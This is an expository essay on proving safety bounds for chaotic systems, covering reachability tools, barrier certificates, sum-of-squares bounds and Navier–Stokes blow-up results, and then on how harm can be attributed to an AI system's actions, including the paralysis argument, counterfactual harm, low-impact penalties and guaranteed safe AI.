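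| Enzyme reactions, largest initial set | 7 | 20 units | JuliaReach 0.9, PRoTECT 4.4, CORA 248, Ariadne 299, DynIbex 1,820 |
| Car avoiding collisions | 10 | One manoeuvre | JuliaReach 32, CORA 152, DynIbex 573 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 linked by algebraic equations | 5 seconds | CORA 299 |

The run times can't be used to rank the programs, because the programs did not always prove the same thing. In the car problem, for example, JuliaReach treated disturbances as constant, while the original problem lets them vary.

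The enzyme problem shows how much an enclosure can overestimate the true set. One concentration started in an interval 0.2 wide. By the end, JuliaReach's enclosure was 0.031 wide, CORA's 0.060, Ariadne's 0.21 and DynIbex's 2.07. The concentration's true range must fit inside the narrowest of these, so at least 98% of DynIbex's width was overestimation.

The linked oscillators were difficult even without chaos. CORA had to split the initial set into 13 parts and flatten the enclosure at two points to keep it from growing too large. The report lists a run time for CORA on this problem, but also describes CORA as unable to finish in a reasonable time. DynIbex needed 363 separate runs, and Ariadne would have needed too many splits to finish.

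Some properties are much easier to prove without following trajectories. In the chemical reaction, the rates of change of the three concentrations add up to zero, so the total concentration never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds.

### Neural-network controllers

A neural network that controls a system can make enclosures grow faster. Suppose a controller measures x and responds with u = −0.5x, so the next state is x + u and the true value halves at every step. If the computer encloses x in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], then adds the intervals, it gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the enclosure is 58 times its original width, while the true set is about a thousandth of its original width. The enclosure grows because adding the intervals ignores how u depends on x, and that dependence is what keeps the system stable.

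Zonotopes and Taylor models can preserve much of this connection if the computer carries them through the network. CORA, for example, can analyse neural networks as well as physical systems. But many networks contain units that switch between two linear rules. If the enclosure includes states on both sides of a switch, the computer must either split the enclosure or add an error that covers both rules. Splitting at 20 switches can produce up to about a million cases. Adding errors widens the enclosure, which makes it cross more switches and require more added error.

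### Probabilistic alternatives

Random sampling avoids these problems. If N independent simulations from random starting states all stay safe, the probability of an unsafe outcome is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of variables, and the simulations can continue beyond the predictability horizon. However, the bound applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and it does not guarantee that every one of them is safe. An AI system that chooses its own actions may bring about states that random sampling almost never includes.

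PRoTECT can calculate a different kind of bound for systems with random noise. It looks for a function B of the state that is never negative, is at most γ in every initial state and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises on average by no more than c per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

γ + cT

To see why, suppose B stops changing once the system becomes unsafe. Its average after T steps is at most γ + cT. The average is also at least p, the probability that the system has become unsafe by then, because B is at least 1 whenever that has happened.

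This bound covers every initial state, unlike random sampling, but it still allows some chance of disaster and holds only if the assumed noise is right. It also weakens with time. With γ = 0.001 and c = 0.0001, the risk is at most 1.1% over 100 steps, but after 9,990 steps the bound reaches 100% and gives no information.

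## Bounds that hold however chaotic the motion

Enclosures of a reachable set widen because they follow a set of states as it moves, and chaos stretches that set. One can often prove a bound without following the motion. The proof needs a function V of the state whose value falls whenever it is above some level. Every trajectory then ends up below that level and stays there, so the bound holds beyond any predictability horizon.

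### A region that traps every Lorenz trajectory

For Lorenz's 1963 equations, one suitable function is

V = rX² + σY² + σ(Z − 2r)²

To find how fast V changes along a trajectory, multiply the slope of V in each variable by that variable's rate of change and add the results:

dV/dt = 2rX × σ(Y − X) + 2σY[X(r − Z) − Y] + 2σ(Z − 2r)(XY − bZ)

The terms in XYZ cancel, as do the terms in XY, which leaves

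dV/dt = −2σ(rX² + Y² + bZ² − 2brZ) = −2σ[rX² + Y² + b(Z − r)² − br²]

The expression in square brackets is positive everywhere outside an ellipsoid centred on X = Y = 0, Z = r, so V can rise only inside the ellipsoid. At the standard settings, V never exceeds about 33,451 there. The region where V is at most 33,500 is therefore an absorbing set, a bounded region that every trajectory enters and never leaves. In this region, X stays between −35 and 35, Y between −58 and 58, and Z below 114.

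These limits are loose. In simulations, Z stays below about 50. A better choice of function is the squared distance from the line Y = 0, Z = r,

R² = Y² + (Z − r)²

which satisfies d(R²)/dt ≤ −2(R² − 836.3). Any excess of R² over 836.3 therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t), and Z eventually stays below 28 + √836.3, or about 56.9. X always moves towards Y, so both eventually stay between −29 and 29. The errors in a forecast meanwhile grow as e^(0.91t), which makes no difference to the proof.

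### Conserved quantities and Lyapunov functions

A conserved quantity, such as the total energy or mass of an isolated system, never changes. In the frictionless pinball game, nobody can predict the ball's position after 12 bounces, but its speed after a thousand bounces is the same as at the start. The limit a conserved quantity gives depends on the starting state, unlike an absorbing set, which is the same for every start.

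Conservation does not always keep a system within bounds. The planets' total energy stays constant if nothing outside disturbs them, but Mercury could still escape if it gained enough energy from the other planets. Most systems also exchange energy and matter with their surroundings, so proving a bound requires limits on those flows. If at most 500 cubic metres of water can enter a reservoir each second, its contents can rise by at most 43.2 million cubic metres in a day, whatever the weather upstream.

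A Lyapunov function is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and decreases along every trajectory that is not already at rest. If a system has such a function, all its trajectories approach the resting state. For Lorenz's equations with r below 1, X²/σ + Y² + Z² is a Lyapunov function, which proves that weak heating never produces lasting circulation. A chaotic system cannot have one, because its trajectories never settle. The functions V and R² above are weaker substitutes that need to decrease only when the state is far from the attractor.

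### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters a particular unsafe set. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every initial state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is decreasing wherever it equals zero.

To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to cross from negative to positive B, which the third condition rules out. For example, let B = R² − 840 in the Lorenz system, and call any state with Z of 57 or more unsafe. Every unsafe state has R² of at least 841, so B is positive there. Where B is zero, R² falls at a rate of at least 7. A trajectory that starts with R² of 840 or less therefore never reaches an unsafe state. PRoTECT searches for a version of this function for systems with random noise.

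A related method puts an upper limit on a quantity Φ. Fantuzzi and Goluskin's *Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization* (2019) uses a function V that is never smaller than Φ and never increases along a trajectory. Φ therefore cannot exceed the largest value of V over the initial states. V may also depend on time, which helps when the limit has to hold only up to a given time.

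### Bounds on long-run averages

On a bounded trajectory, the average of dV/dt over a time T is [V(end) − V(start)]/T, which approaches zero as T grows. Adding dV/dt to Φ therefore leaves Φ's long-run average unchanged. If

Φ + dV/dt ≤ U

for every state, the long-run average of Φ cannot exceed U, even if Φ itself often does.

Goluskin (2016), in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, credits Willem Malkus with proving that the average of Z in Lorenz's equations is at most r − 1, which is 27 at the standard settings. One way to prove it, adapted from Edgar Knobloch's proof for Z², uses

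V = (0.1X² + Y² + Z² − 54Z)/144

Substituting Lorenz's equations into dV/dt gives

Z + dV/dt = 27 − (Z − 27)²/27 − (X − Y)²/72

Squares are never negative, so the right-hand side never exceeds 27.

The average on the chaotic attractor is lower, at about 23.55, which Goluskin calculated from a simulation with more than 13 million circuits. The bound is higher because it covers every trajectory, including two that stay at a fixed point. At X = Y = ±8.49 and Z = 27, all three rates of change are zero, so a system placed exactly at either point stays there and has an average of 27. No bound that covers all trajectories can therefore be lower than 27. Both points are unstable, so almost any disturbance sends the system back to the chaotic attractor, and a typical trajectory has the lower average.

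This extra margin matters if someone can influence the system. In a laboratory experiment left to itself, 23.55 is the useful figure. A controller that makes small, well-timed corrections might hold the system near one of the unstable points, where the average could be close to 27. Random noise keeps pushing the system away from these points, and Goluskin cites methods that account for noise when proving bounds.

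### Searching for V with sums of squares

A good V is hard to guess for a complicated system. Tobasco, Goluskin and Doering's *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* (2017) proves that if all trajectories end up in a bounded region, there are choices of V that bring U as close as we like to the highest average on any trajectory.

If the equations are polynomials, a computer can search for V. It starts with a polynomial V whose coefficients are unknown and forms

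S = U − Φ − dV/dt

S must never be negative, but checking this for a general polynomial is too slow except in small cases. The computer instead requires S to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, as in the proof for Z, where S = (Z − 27)²/27 + (X − Y)²/72. To do this it writes

S = mᵀQm

where m is a list of products of the variables, such as X, XY and Z², and Q is a symmetric matrix. S is a sum of squares if some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv is never negative for any list of numbers v. Finding the lowest U for which such a Q exists is a semidefinite program. This kind of problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

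Goluskin bounded the averages of 18 products of X, Y and Z. To judge the bounds, he compared them with averages on the steady states, a long chaotic trajectory and 1,424 repeating orbits. Allowing higher powers in V made the bounds much tighter. The table shows how far each proved bound exceeds the highest known average.

| Highest power in V | Average of Y² | Average of Z⁴ | Average of Y⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
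| 2 | 525% | No bound | No bound |
| 4 | 8.3% | 7.3% | 353% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 48% |
| 8 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The slight worsening in the last row for Y² and Z⁴ comes from rounding. Numerical solutions usually violate the conditions by a tiny amount, which can make a false bound look true. Goluskin therefore used interval arithmetic to add a safety margin, and the margin grows with the size of the problem. For some small problems he found exact solutions, which need no margin. He used one of these to prove that, at the standard values of σ and b, the average of Z³ is at most (r − 1)³ for every r of at least 1, whereas simulations cover only the values of r that someone runs.

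Ten of the 18 averages appear to be highest on the shortest repeating orbit, which is unstable. A good V helps researchers find such orbits. *Optimal time averages in non-autonomous nonlinear dynamical systems* (2020) explains that trajectories with nearly the highest average spend much of their time where Φ + dV/dt is close to U, so researchers can search there. *Finding extremal periodic orbits with polynomial optimisation* (2019) applies this idea to a nine-variable model of a fluid whose layers slide past one another.

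### Neural networks that propose functions

Neural networks can also suggest candidates for V. In 2024 Alberto Alfarano, François Charton and Amaury Hayat trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to read a system's equations and write out a Lyapunov function. Solved examples were too rare for training, so they worked backwards, choosing the function first and then constructing a system to match it. For instance, x² + y² falls along every trajectory of

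dx/dt = −x + yg

dy/dt = −y − xg

whatever g is, because the terms with g cancel and leave −2x² − 2y². Choosing g = x² − 3y and multiplying out gives dx/dt = −x + x²y − 3y² and dy/dt = −y − x³ + 3xy, from which the function is much harder to see. The trained network outperformed existing solvers on polynomial systems and also found functions for systems with other kinds of equations.

A separate program can verify a network's guess, so wrong guesses waste only time. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao had earlier combined the two steps by training a network to represent V. A checker searched for states where the conditions failed, and they added those states to the training data until the checker found none. In large systems, the check becomes the bottleneck. If a network finds no function, one may still exist.

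A learned model of a chaotic system can drift to impossible values in a long simulation. To prevent this, one can build the bound into the model. Let g(x) be the rate of change that the network predicts, and let V be a chosen or learned function that grows without limit far away. The model then uses the corrected rate

f = g − ∇V × max[0, ∇V·g + α(V − c)] / |∇V|²

where ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and α and c are positive constants. The correction is zero if the prediction already satisfies dV/dt ≤ −α(V − c), and is otherwise just large enough to make it do so. For example, with α = 1, c = 50 and V = 100, V must fall at a rate of at least 50. If the network predicts that V will rise at a rate of 10, the correction lowers that rate by 60. Sunbochen Tang, Themistoklis Sapsis and Navid Azizan used a correction of this kind in 2024 and learned V together with the model.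 It guarantees that the model's trajectories stay bounded, but the real system may behave differently.

### Bounds for systems with many variables

Sum-of-squares searches quickly become too large as the number of variables grows. If S contains powers up to 8, the list m contains all products of the variables up to the fourth power. That list has 35 entries for 3 variables, 715 for 9 and about 42 billion for 1,000. Q has a row and a column for each entry. Symmetries reduce these numbers, but not nearly enough for a weather model.

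A simple function may still work if the equations have the right structure. In the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, let S be the sum of the squares of all 264 variables. The products in the equations only move this "energy" between variables, so they cancel in the total, as do the terms that link the slow and fast variables. Friction and the steady driving force remain:

dS/dt = −2ΣX² − 20ΣY² + 40ΣX

Since 40X is never more than X² + 400, and there are eight slow variables, this gives

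dS/dt ≤ −S + 3,200

S therefore ends up at or below about 3,200, and no single variable can stay above about 57. The same argument works for any number of variables, but the limits grow with that number. A thousand times as many slow variables would raise the limit on S to 3.2 million. The limit on any one variable would rise to about 1,800, because the proof doesn't rule out all the energy collecting in one variable.

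### Whether a fluid's speed has a limit

The same weakness affects the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions. Without an outside force, a fluid's total kinetic energy cannot increase, because viscosity turns it into heat. But if the same energy concentrates in a region half as wide, with an eighth of the volume, the speed there rises 2.8-fold. The energy law alone does not prevent this from continuing without end. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down in this way, which mathematicians call blow-up.

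Mathematicians had long suspected that the energy law would not be enough to prevent blowup. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) constructed a modified equation with the same energy law and essentially the same general estimates as the real one, and proved that its solutions can blow up. A proof that real flows stay smooth would therefore have to use some finer property of the equations than these.

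In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that flows can blow up under an outside force. A group of 10,000 AI agents found it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and the proof checker Lean verified it. The fluid starts at rest and the force is smooth at every moment. The fluid's energy stays finite, but its speed grows without limit near one point as time approaches 1. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain that the construction starts from a flow that shrinks towards the point while roughly keeping its shape. This flow alone would need a force that is not smooth, so rapid small pulses cancel the non-smooth part of that force.

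The official problem allows an outside force, but most experts had wanted an answer without one, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that flows with two key features of OpenAI's construction cannot blow up without a force, so showing blow-up without one would require a different construction. Such flows also cannot blow up under a well-behaved analytic force, one that a power series describes around every point.

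Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster gave a proof on 20 November 2026 that a flow can blow up with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the strategy. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean proof takes the computed pattern as an assumption and that a separate interval-arithmetic calculation handles the numbers.

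An infinite sequence of ever smaller patterns can fit into a finite time for the same reason that Lorenz's turnover times have a finite sum. Laín-Sanclemente's *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026) describes another construction, used for related fluid equations, in which each layer of swirling fluid makes a much smaller and faster layer grow.

Smooth three-dimensional flows therefore have no general speed limit, although the limit on total energy still holds. Real air cannot reach infinite speed, because it would first stop behaving like the continuous, incompressible fluid that the equations assume. A computer model with a finite grid does have a speed limit if its equations preserve the energy law, but halving the grid spacing raises that limit 2.8-fold. The new proofs concern specially constructed flows, so they do not settle whether the equations have a strict butterfly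 effect in ordinary turbulence.

### Errors in the equations

A bound can change little under errors that would ruin a forecast. Suppose an unknown push of total size at most 1 is added to the rates of change of Y and Z in Lorenz's equations. The push can make any particular trajectory unrecognisable, but it raises the guaranteed limit on Z only from 56.9 to about 57.4, because R still falls whenever R is large enough.

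Errors that grow with the state are more dangerous. Suppose the true equation for Z contains an extra term, 0.0001Z². On the attractor this term is at most about 0.25, which a researcher could easily miss. But if X and Y are zero and Z starts above about 26,700, the extra term exceeds the friction and Z becomes infinite in finite time, so it is no longer true that every trajectory ends up in a bounded region. A barrier at R = 29.5 would still hold, because the extra term stays well below 1 inside it.

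The choice of force can matter similarly for fluids. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) prove that near every smooth flow there is another that starts with the same velocity and blows up under a slightly different smooth force. Whether the difference counts as slight depends on how one measures it. For a fluid that starts at rest, forces that cause blow-up lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force if the measure gives little weight to fine detail, but not if it gives fine detail more weight. To exclude blow-up, a verifier would therefore have to know the fine detail of the force as well as its overall strength.

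## Blaming an action when every action changes the distant future

A proof that an AI system does no harm needs a rule for which bad outcomes to blame on the system, as well as a mathematical bound on which outcomes are possible. Suppose a delivery robot takes a detour because its usual street is blocked. The detour stirs the air differently and delays a few cars. Within weeks the weather differs in detail from what it would have been, and six months later a storm wrecks a house. If the robot had waited at the blocked street, that storm would almost certainly not have struck.

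Under the usual "but-for" test, an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The detour passes this test, but so does nearly everything anyone else in the city did that day.

Friction might damp out a disturbance as small as a butterfly's, but the problem arises even without effects on the weather, because actions can change who is conceived. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out that a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child later does, including any car accidents, then depends on the delay. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act that slightly alters 700,000 person-days has probably changed a conception. This estimate seems cautious, because if people live about 29,000 days and have one child each, that many days would include about 24 conceptions.

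### Dependence without a change in probability

Suppose that storms this severe strike the town on one day in 1,000. Months ahead, the chance of a storm on a given date is 0.1% whether or not the robot takes the detour. If the robot takes the detour and a storm strikes, the weather that day without the detour would have been effectively independent, with the same 0.1% chance of a storm. We can therefore be 99.9% sure that the storm would not have struck without the detour, even though the detour made it no more likely. The rarer the disaster, the more confidently we would blame the robot under the but-for test.

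Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, explains this by mixing, the way chaos spreads any small group of states across the whole attractor. For an event A now and an event B at a later time t,

P(B at t | A) → P(B), as t increases

so A eventually tells us nothing about whether B will happen. Lorenz made a similar point in 1972, when he said that a flap that can help set off a tornado can equally well help prevent one. Park concludes that the ordinary idea of causation gives no definite answer about whether the flap causes the tornado.

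Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is even a fact about how history would have gone otherwise. "If the robot had waited" doesn't specify the robot's position to the millimetre, and different positions lead to different weather. This is a strong objection to claims that the world as a whole would have been better or worse, but a weaker one to the claim that one rare storm very probably would not have struck, since nearly all the possible positions lead to weather without that storm.

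### Unknown effects that cancel and unknown effects that do not

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used the future's sensitivity to present acts to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument in steps. Many acts affect who is born, and their effects multiply through later generations, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. If consequentialism is true, we therefore have almost no idea whether such acts, including Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, are right. But we know that decision was wrong, so consequentialism must be false.

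Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, an ancestor of Hitler. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, replies that if the world contains genuine chance, sparing her may have made Hitler himself possible without making someone like him any more likely. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the odds of drawing it afterwards.

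Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts that nobody can know which of two acts will turn out better, and rejects the idea that distant effects cancel out. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the typical size of their total grows in proportion to √n. With 10,000 effects, that size is about 80.

But their expected values cancel. For every way the detour could lead to a disaster, there is an equally plausible way that waiting could lead to the same disaster. These possibilities don't change the difference in expected value between the two acts, so which act is better depends on the foreseeable effects.

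This reply uses a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Applied carelessly, the principle contradicts itself. The chance that an unseen book is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but lower if we list every colour. Greaves thinks the principle clearly works when each story about an act's effects has a matching story about the alternative's. For distant weather, equal probabilities have a firmer basis, because mixing produces them whatever we know.

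Other unknown effects don't come in matching pairs. Greaves considers a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the population, which may do good or harm. The arguments for each are serious but very different, and nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. Deploying a million delivery robots raises similar difficulties if it might reduce road accidents but also put many drivers out of work.

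*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) is more optimistic, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. The distinction does seem sound for the robot's effect on distant storms, where the symmetry comes from the physics. Statistics about patterns of action help less with the bednets, because the pattern's long-term effects are what is in dispute.

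### The paralysis argument

Equal expected harms and benefits do not cancel out for people who believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magic dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and whoever rolls the dice gets a dollar. Most people who hold this belief would refuse to roll. But driving to the supermarket is much the same, since it will eventually cause some deaths and prevent others.

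Suppose that a death you cause counts twice as much as a life you save, and that the drive will cause 100 deaths and prevent 100. The total is 100 − 200 = −100, and the benefit of getting groceries is too small to offset that. If you stay at home and merely allow whatever happens, the total is zero. On this reasoning, you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd, and use it to argue against the usual moral distinctions between doing and allowing harm and between harming and benefiting. They suggest that one could escape the conclusion by devoting one's life to improving the long-term future, which is extremely demanding.

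Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had already based a similar argument on the butterfly effect. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring, partly because chaotic systems keep their large-scale order. But the number of storms can stay the same while the houses they hit change, and the argument depends only on harm to particular people.

One way to avoid blaming every action is to excuse harms to people the actor could not identify. Nye objects with a case in which a dictator is about to shoot five people. You can stop him by shooting one person yourself, or by pressing a button that sends killer robots after four people chosen from everyone in the world. Excusing harm to unknown victims would favour the button, even though it kills four people instead of one.

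A better reply is that the drive raises nobody's risk. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) argues that, for behaviour of this kind, doing harm is no worse than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen object to a similar reply by imagining a town that is considering buying a computer-controlled ambulance, which will run over a pedestrian if necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Buying it might lower everyone's risk of death, but they think it would still be wrong.

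When the ambulance's computer decides not to brake, a particular pedestrian's risk of death jumps to nearly 100%, and the computer has enough information to predict this. The delivery robot never makes a decision that it can predict will almost certainly kill a particular person. A rule that requires risks to be checked at every decision, and not just at the time of purchase, would therefore forbid the ambulance's behaviour and allow the robot's detour.

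### Responsibility as a change in probability

Greenhouse gases have changed the details of the weather everywhere, so hardly any recent storm would have happened in the same way without them. Climate scientists therefore measure how much emissions have changed the probability of a type of event. Let P₁ be its probability in the present climate and P₀ its probability without human influence. The fraction of attributable risk is

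FAR = 1 − P₀/P₁

If P₁ = 0.10 and P₀ = 0.04, the fraction is 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.6. In 1,000 years of the present climate, we would expect about 100 years with such an event, compared with 40 without human influence, so 60% of the 100 are extra. A negative fraction means human influence made the event less likely.

The fraction is not the probability that a particular event would have been absent without the emissions. If the weather in the two worlds is unrelated, that probability is 1 − P₀, because the world without emissions has its own independent chance, P₀, of the event.

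| Influence and event | P₁ | P₀ | FAR | Chance that this event would have been absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions and the event above | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 96% |
| Robot's detour and a distant storm | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 99.9% |

The FAR separates the emissions from the detour, and the but-for test does not.

Some extreme events depend on unusual wind patterns that climate models simulate badly, so estimates of P₀ and P₁ for these events are unreliable. The storyline method takes the wind pattern as given and calculates how much hotter or wetter climate change made the event. It does not address whether climate change also made the pattern more common.

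Forecast-based attribution combines the two approaches. In 2024 Nicholas Leach and colleagues applied it to the heatwave of June 2021 in the Pacific Northwest, when the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C. They reran ECMWF forecasts that had predicted the heatwave, using pre-industrial carbon dioxide levels and ocean temperatures. They estimated that human influence had made the heatwave at least 8 times more likely, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 50. A factor of 8 gives a FAR of about 0.88, and the range gives 0.5 to 0.98. Forecasts that start a few days before the event nearly fix the wind pattern, as in a storyline. Earlier starts let it vary more, which brings the result closer to an ordinary probability estimate.

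### Definitions of harm for machines

An AI system that is supposed to avoid harm needs a definition it can calculate. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the action taken with a default action, such as giving no treatment. If the outcome was y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max[0, U(y*) − U(y)]

Here y* is any outcome the default action might have produced, and U is an outcome's value to the person affected. The formula counts only outcomes that would have been better than the actual one.

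Richens and colleagues illustrate counterfactual harm with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. The second cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is the same, but half of those it kills would have lived without it. Its expected harm is therefore 0.1 deaths per patient, compared with zero for the first. Richens and colleagues propose that machines maximise U − λh, where U is benefit, h is harm, and a positive λ makes the machines avoid harm even when doing so somewhat reduces the expected benefit.

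Now suppose that the robot's default action is to wait and that a storm would do £10 million of damage. If the detour replaces the distant weather with an independent draw, its expected harm is

0.001 × 0.999 × £10 million = £9,990

for one town on one day. The expected benefit from storms prevented is also £9,990, but the formula gives extra weight to the harm. Adding up all later towns and days would make the penalty enormous. Waiting has no penalty, because it is the default, so the robot would wait forever. This is the paralysis argument in a machine's objective.

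If the robot's model instead treats storms as background events that its actions cannot affect, the same storms occur in both worlds and the detour does no harm. Both models give storms a 0.1% chance with or without the detour, so records of how often storms occur cannot show which model is right. From the probabilities alone, the expected harm could be anything from zero to £10,000. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) similarly finds that, under certain assumptions, observational data can bound average harm.

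Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if

- the person ends up below the default level, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation is to change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. Suppose that Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so under a simple but-for test the heart attack did no harm. Holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him gives the sensible answer that the heart attack harmed him. The default level also explains why Batman doesn't harm Robin by deciding not to give him golf clubs, if Robin had no reason to expect any.

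The detour counts as harm under this definition if the model includes all of the weather and the default is an undamaged house. Lowering the default to allow for storm damage would clear the robot, but it would also clear someone who deliberately steered a storm at the town.

Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens and colleagues' definition, if following medical guidelines is the default action, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction has done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the causal definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is impractical except for small models. Neither definition solves the robot's problem, because the answer depends on whether someone chose to include the weather in the model.

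### Measuring impact in coarse variables

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein took a different approach, proposing a low-impact AI that would maximise u − μR, where u is its ordinary goal, R measures how much it changes the world and μ sets the size of the penalty. If R compared every molecule, every action would count as having a huge impact. They therefore suggested comparing the expected values of a very large number of coarse variables, such as air pressure in a city or closing prices on a stock exchange, with and without the AI.

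Shiller's "probability shift" is one possible R. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across broad groups of possible futures. If a coin's chance of heads rises from 50% to 60%, its chance of tails falls from 50% to 40%, so the shift is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. For the detour's effect on distant storms, the shift is practically zero. A large fleet could still have a measurable effect, but if averages respond smoothly, a small change would not have a disproportionate effect.

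The choice of variables is a weakness because one person's death may barely change any city-wide average, so a robot that runs someone over could still have a low score. Separate systems can also have a large effect together. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs that each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid, which the laser can deflect only with both coordinates. They intended this arrangement to produce a large, useful effect, but it could also produce a harmful one.

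| Test | Result for the detour and the distant storm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Harm, with 99.9% confidence | Nearly every act fails |
| Attributable risk | No responsibility | Can miss harm from an action that lowers overall risk |
| Counterfactual harm | £0 to £10,000 per town per day | Depends on an untestable part of the model |
| Causal definition | Harm, if the model includes the weather | Depends on the model and the default level |
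| Low impact | Practically no impact | Can miss harm to individuals |

### What a change in probability leaves out

Attributable risk cannot define harm by itself. The second medical treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 20%, a FAR of −1.5, but half of the treated patients who die would have lived without it. Raising the probability of harm is therefore not necessary for causing it, nor is it sufficient, since a drunk driver may get home without hitting anyone.

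Raising the probability of harm can be enough to make an action wrong. Hájek describes a psychopath who considers building a doomsday device that will go off if a coin lands heads. We can't truthfully say that billions of people would die if he built it, only that they might, and the 50% risk is reason enough not to build it. When harms lie beyond the predictability horizon, a change in probability is the only difference people can consider when choosing. People can often trace the mechanism behind nearby harms, so the counterfactual and causal definitions are more useful for those cases.

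Any such probability depends on what the actor knows. In a deterministic world, someone with perfect knowledge would know whether the detour leads to the storm, and could choose a route to cause it. Foreseeability limits responsibility to what the actor knew or could reasonably have found out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected causal harm using the AI's own internal model, but assigning blame by that definition would excuse harm that results from ignorance. If the robot parks on a storm drain before heavy rain, its operator should not escape blame because the robot's model contains no drains. A fairer standard would use the information a competent operator could have obtained, including the day's forecast.

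An effect can be foreseeable without being likely. Greaves includes very unlikely effects if we have clear reason to think that the choice makes them more or less probable. MacAskill and Mogensen show that a fixed probability cut-off would fail because it ignores the size of the possible harm. A rule that let people ignore any risk below one in a million would let someone press a button with a slightly smaller chance of killing one person. It would also let them press the button if it had the same chance of killing a million people, which is plainly worse.

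Some foreseeable risks are too small to measure for a single action. To detect, at two standard errors, that an action raises the risk of a storm from 0.1% to 0.101%, we would need about 80 million simulations with the action and 80 million without it. But a risk can be undetectable without being zero. Suppose that each detour adds one chance in 100 million of killing someone through air pollution. A million robots that each make ten detours a day would cause about 37 deaths a year. No victim's family could prove which detour was responsible, or even that the pollution came from a robot. The victims bear this risk unless the fleet's operators have to pay for the expected harm in advance, through a charge on each journey or compulsory insurance.

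## Limiting safety claims to what can be predicted

A safety proof for an AI system could cover only quantities that stay predictable, and leave out the distant storms and accidents that nobody can foresee. For an AI that runs a reservoir, these quantities might be the water level over the next three days, the yearly risk of overflow, or a level that the water can never exceed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

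*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier for safety proofs. The specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it need not be complete or exact. Where possible, it should overestimate the range of outcomes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a virus. To guarantee that it cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins would help it enter a human cell, without predicting the course of an illness. Because this check overestimates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

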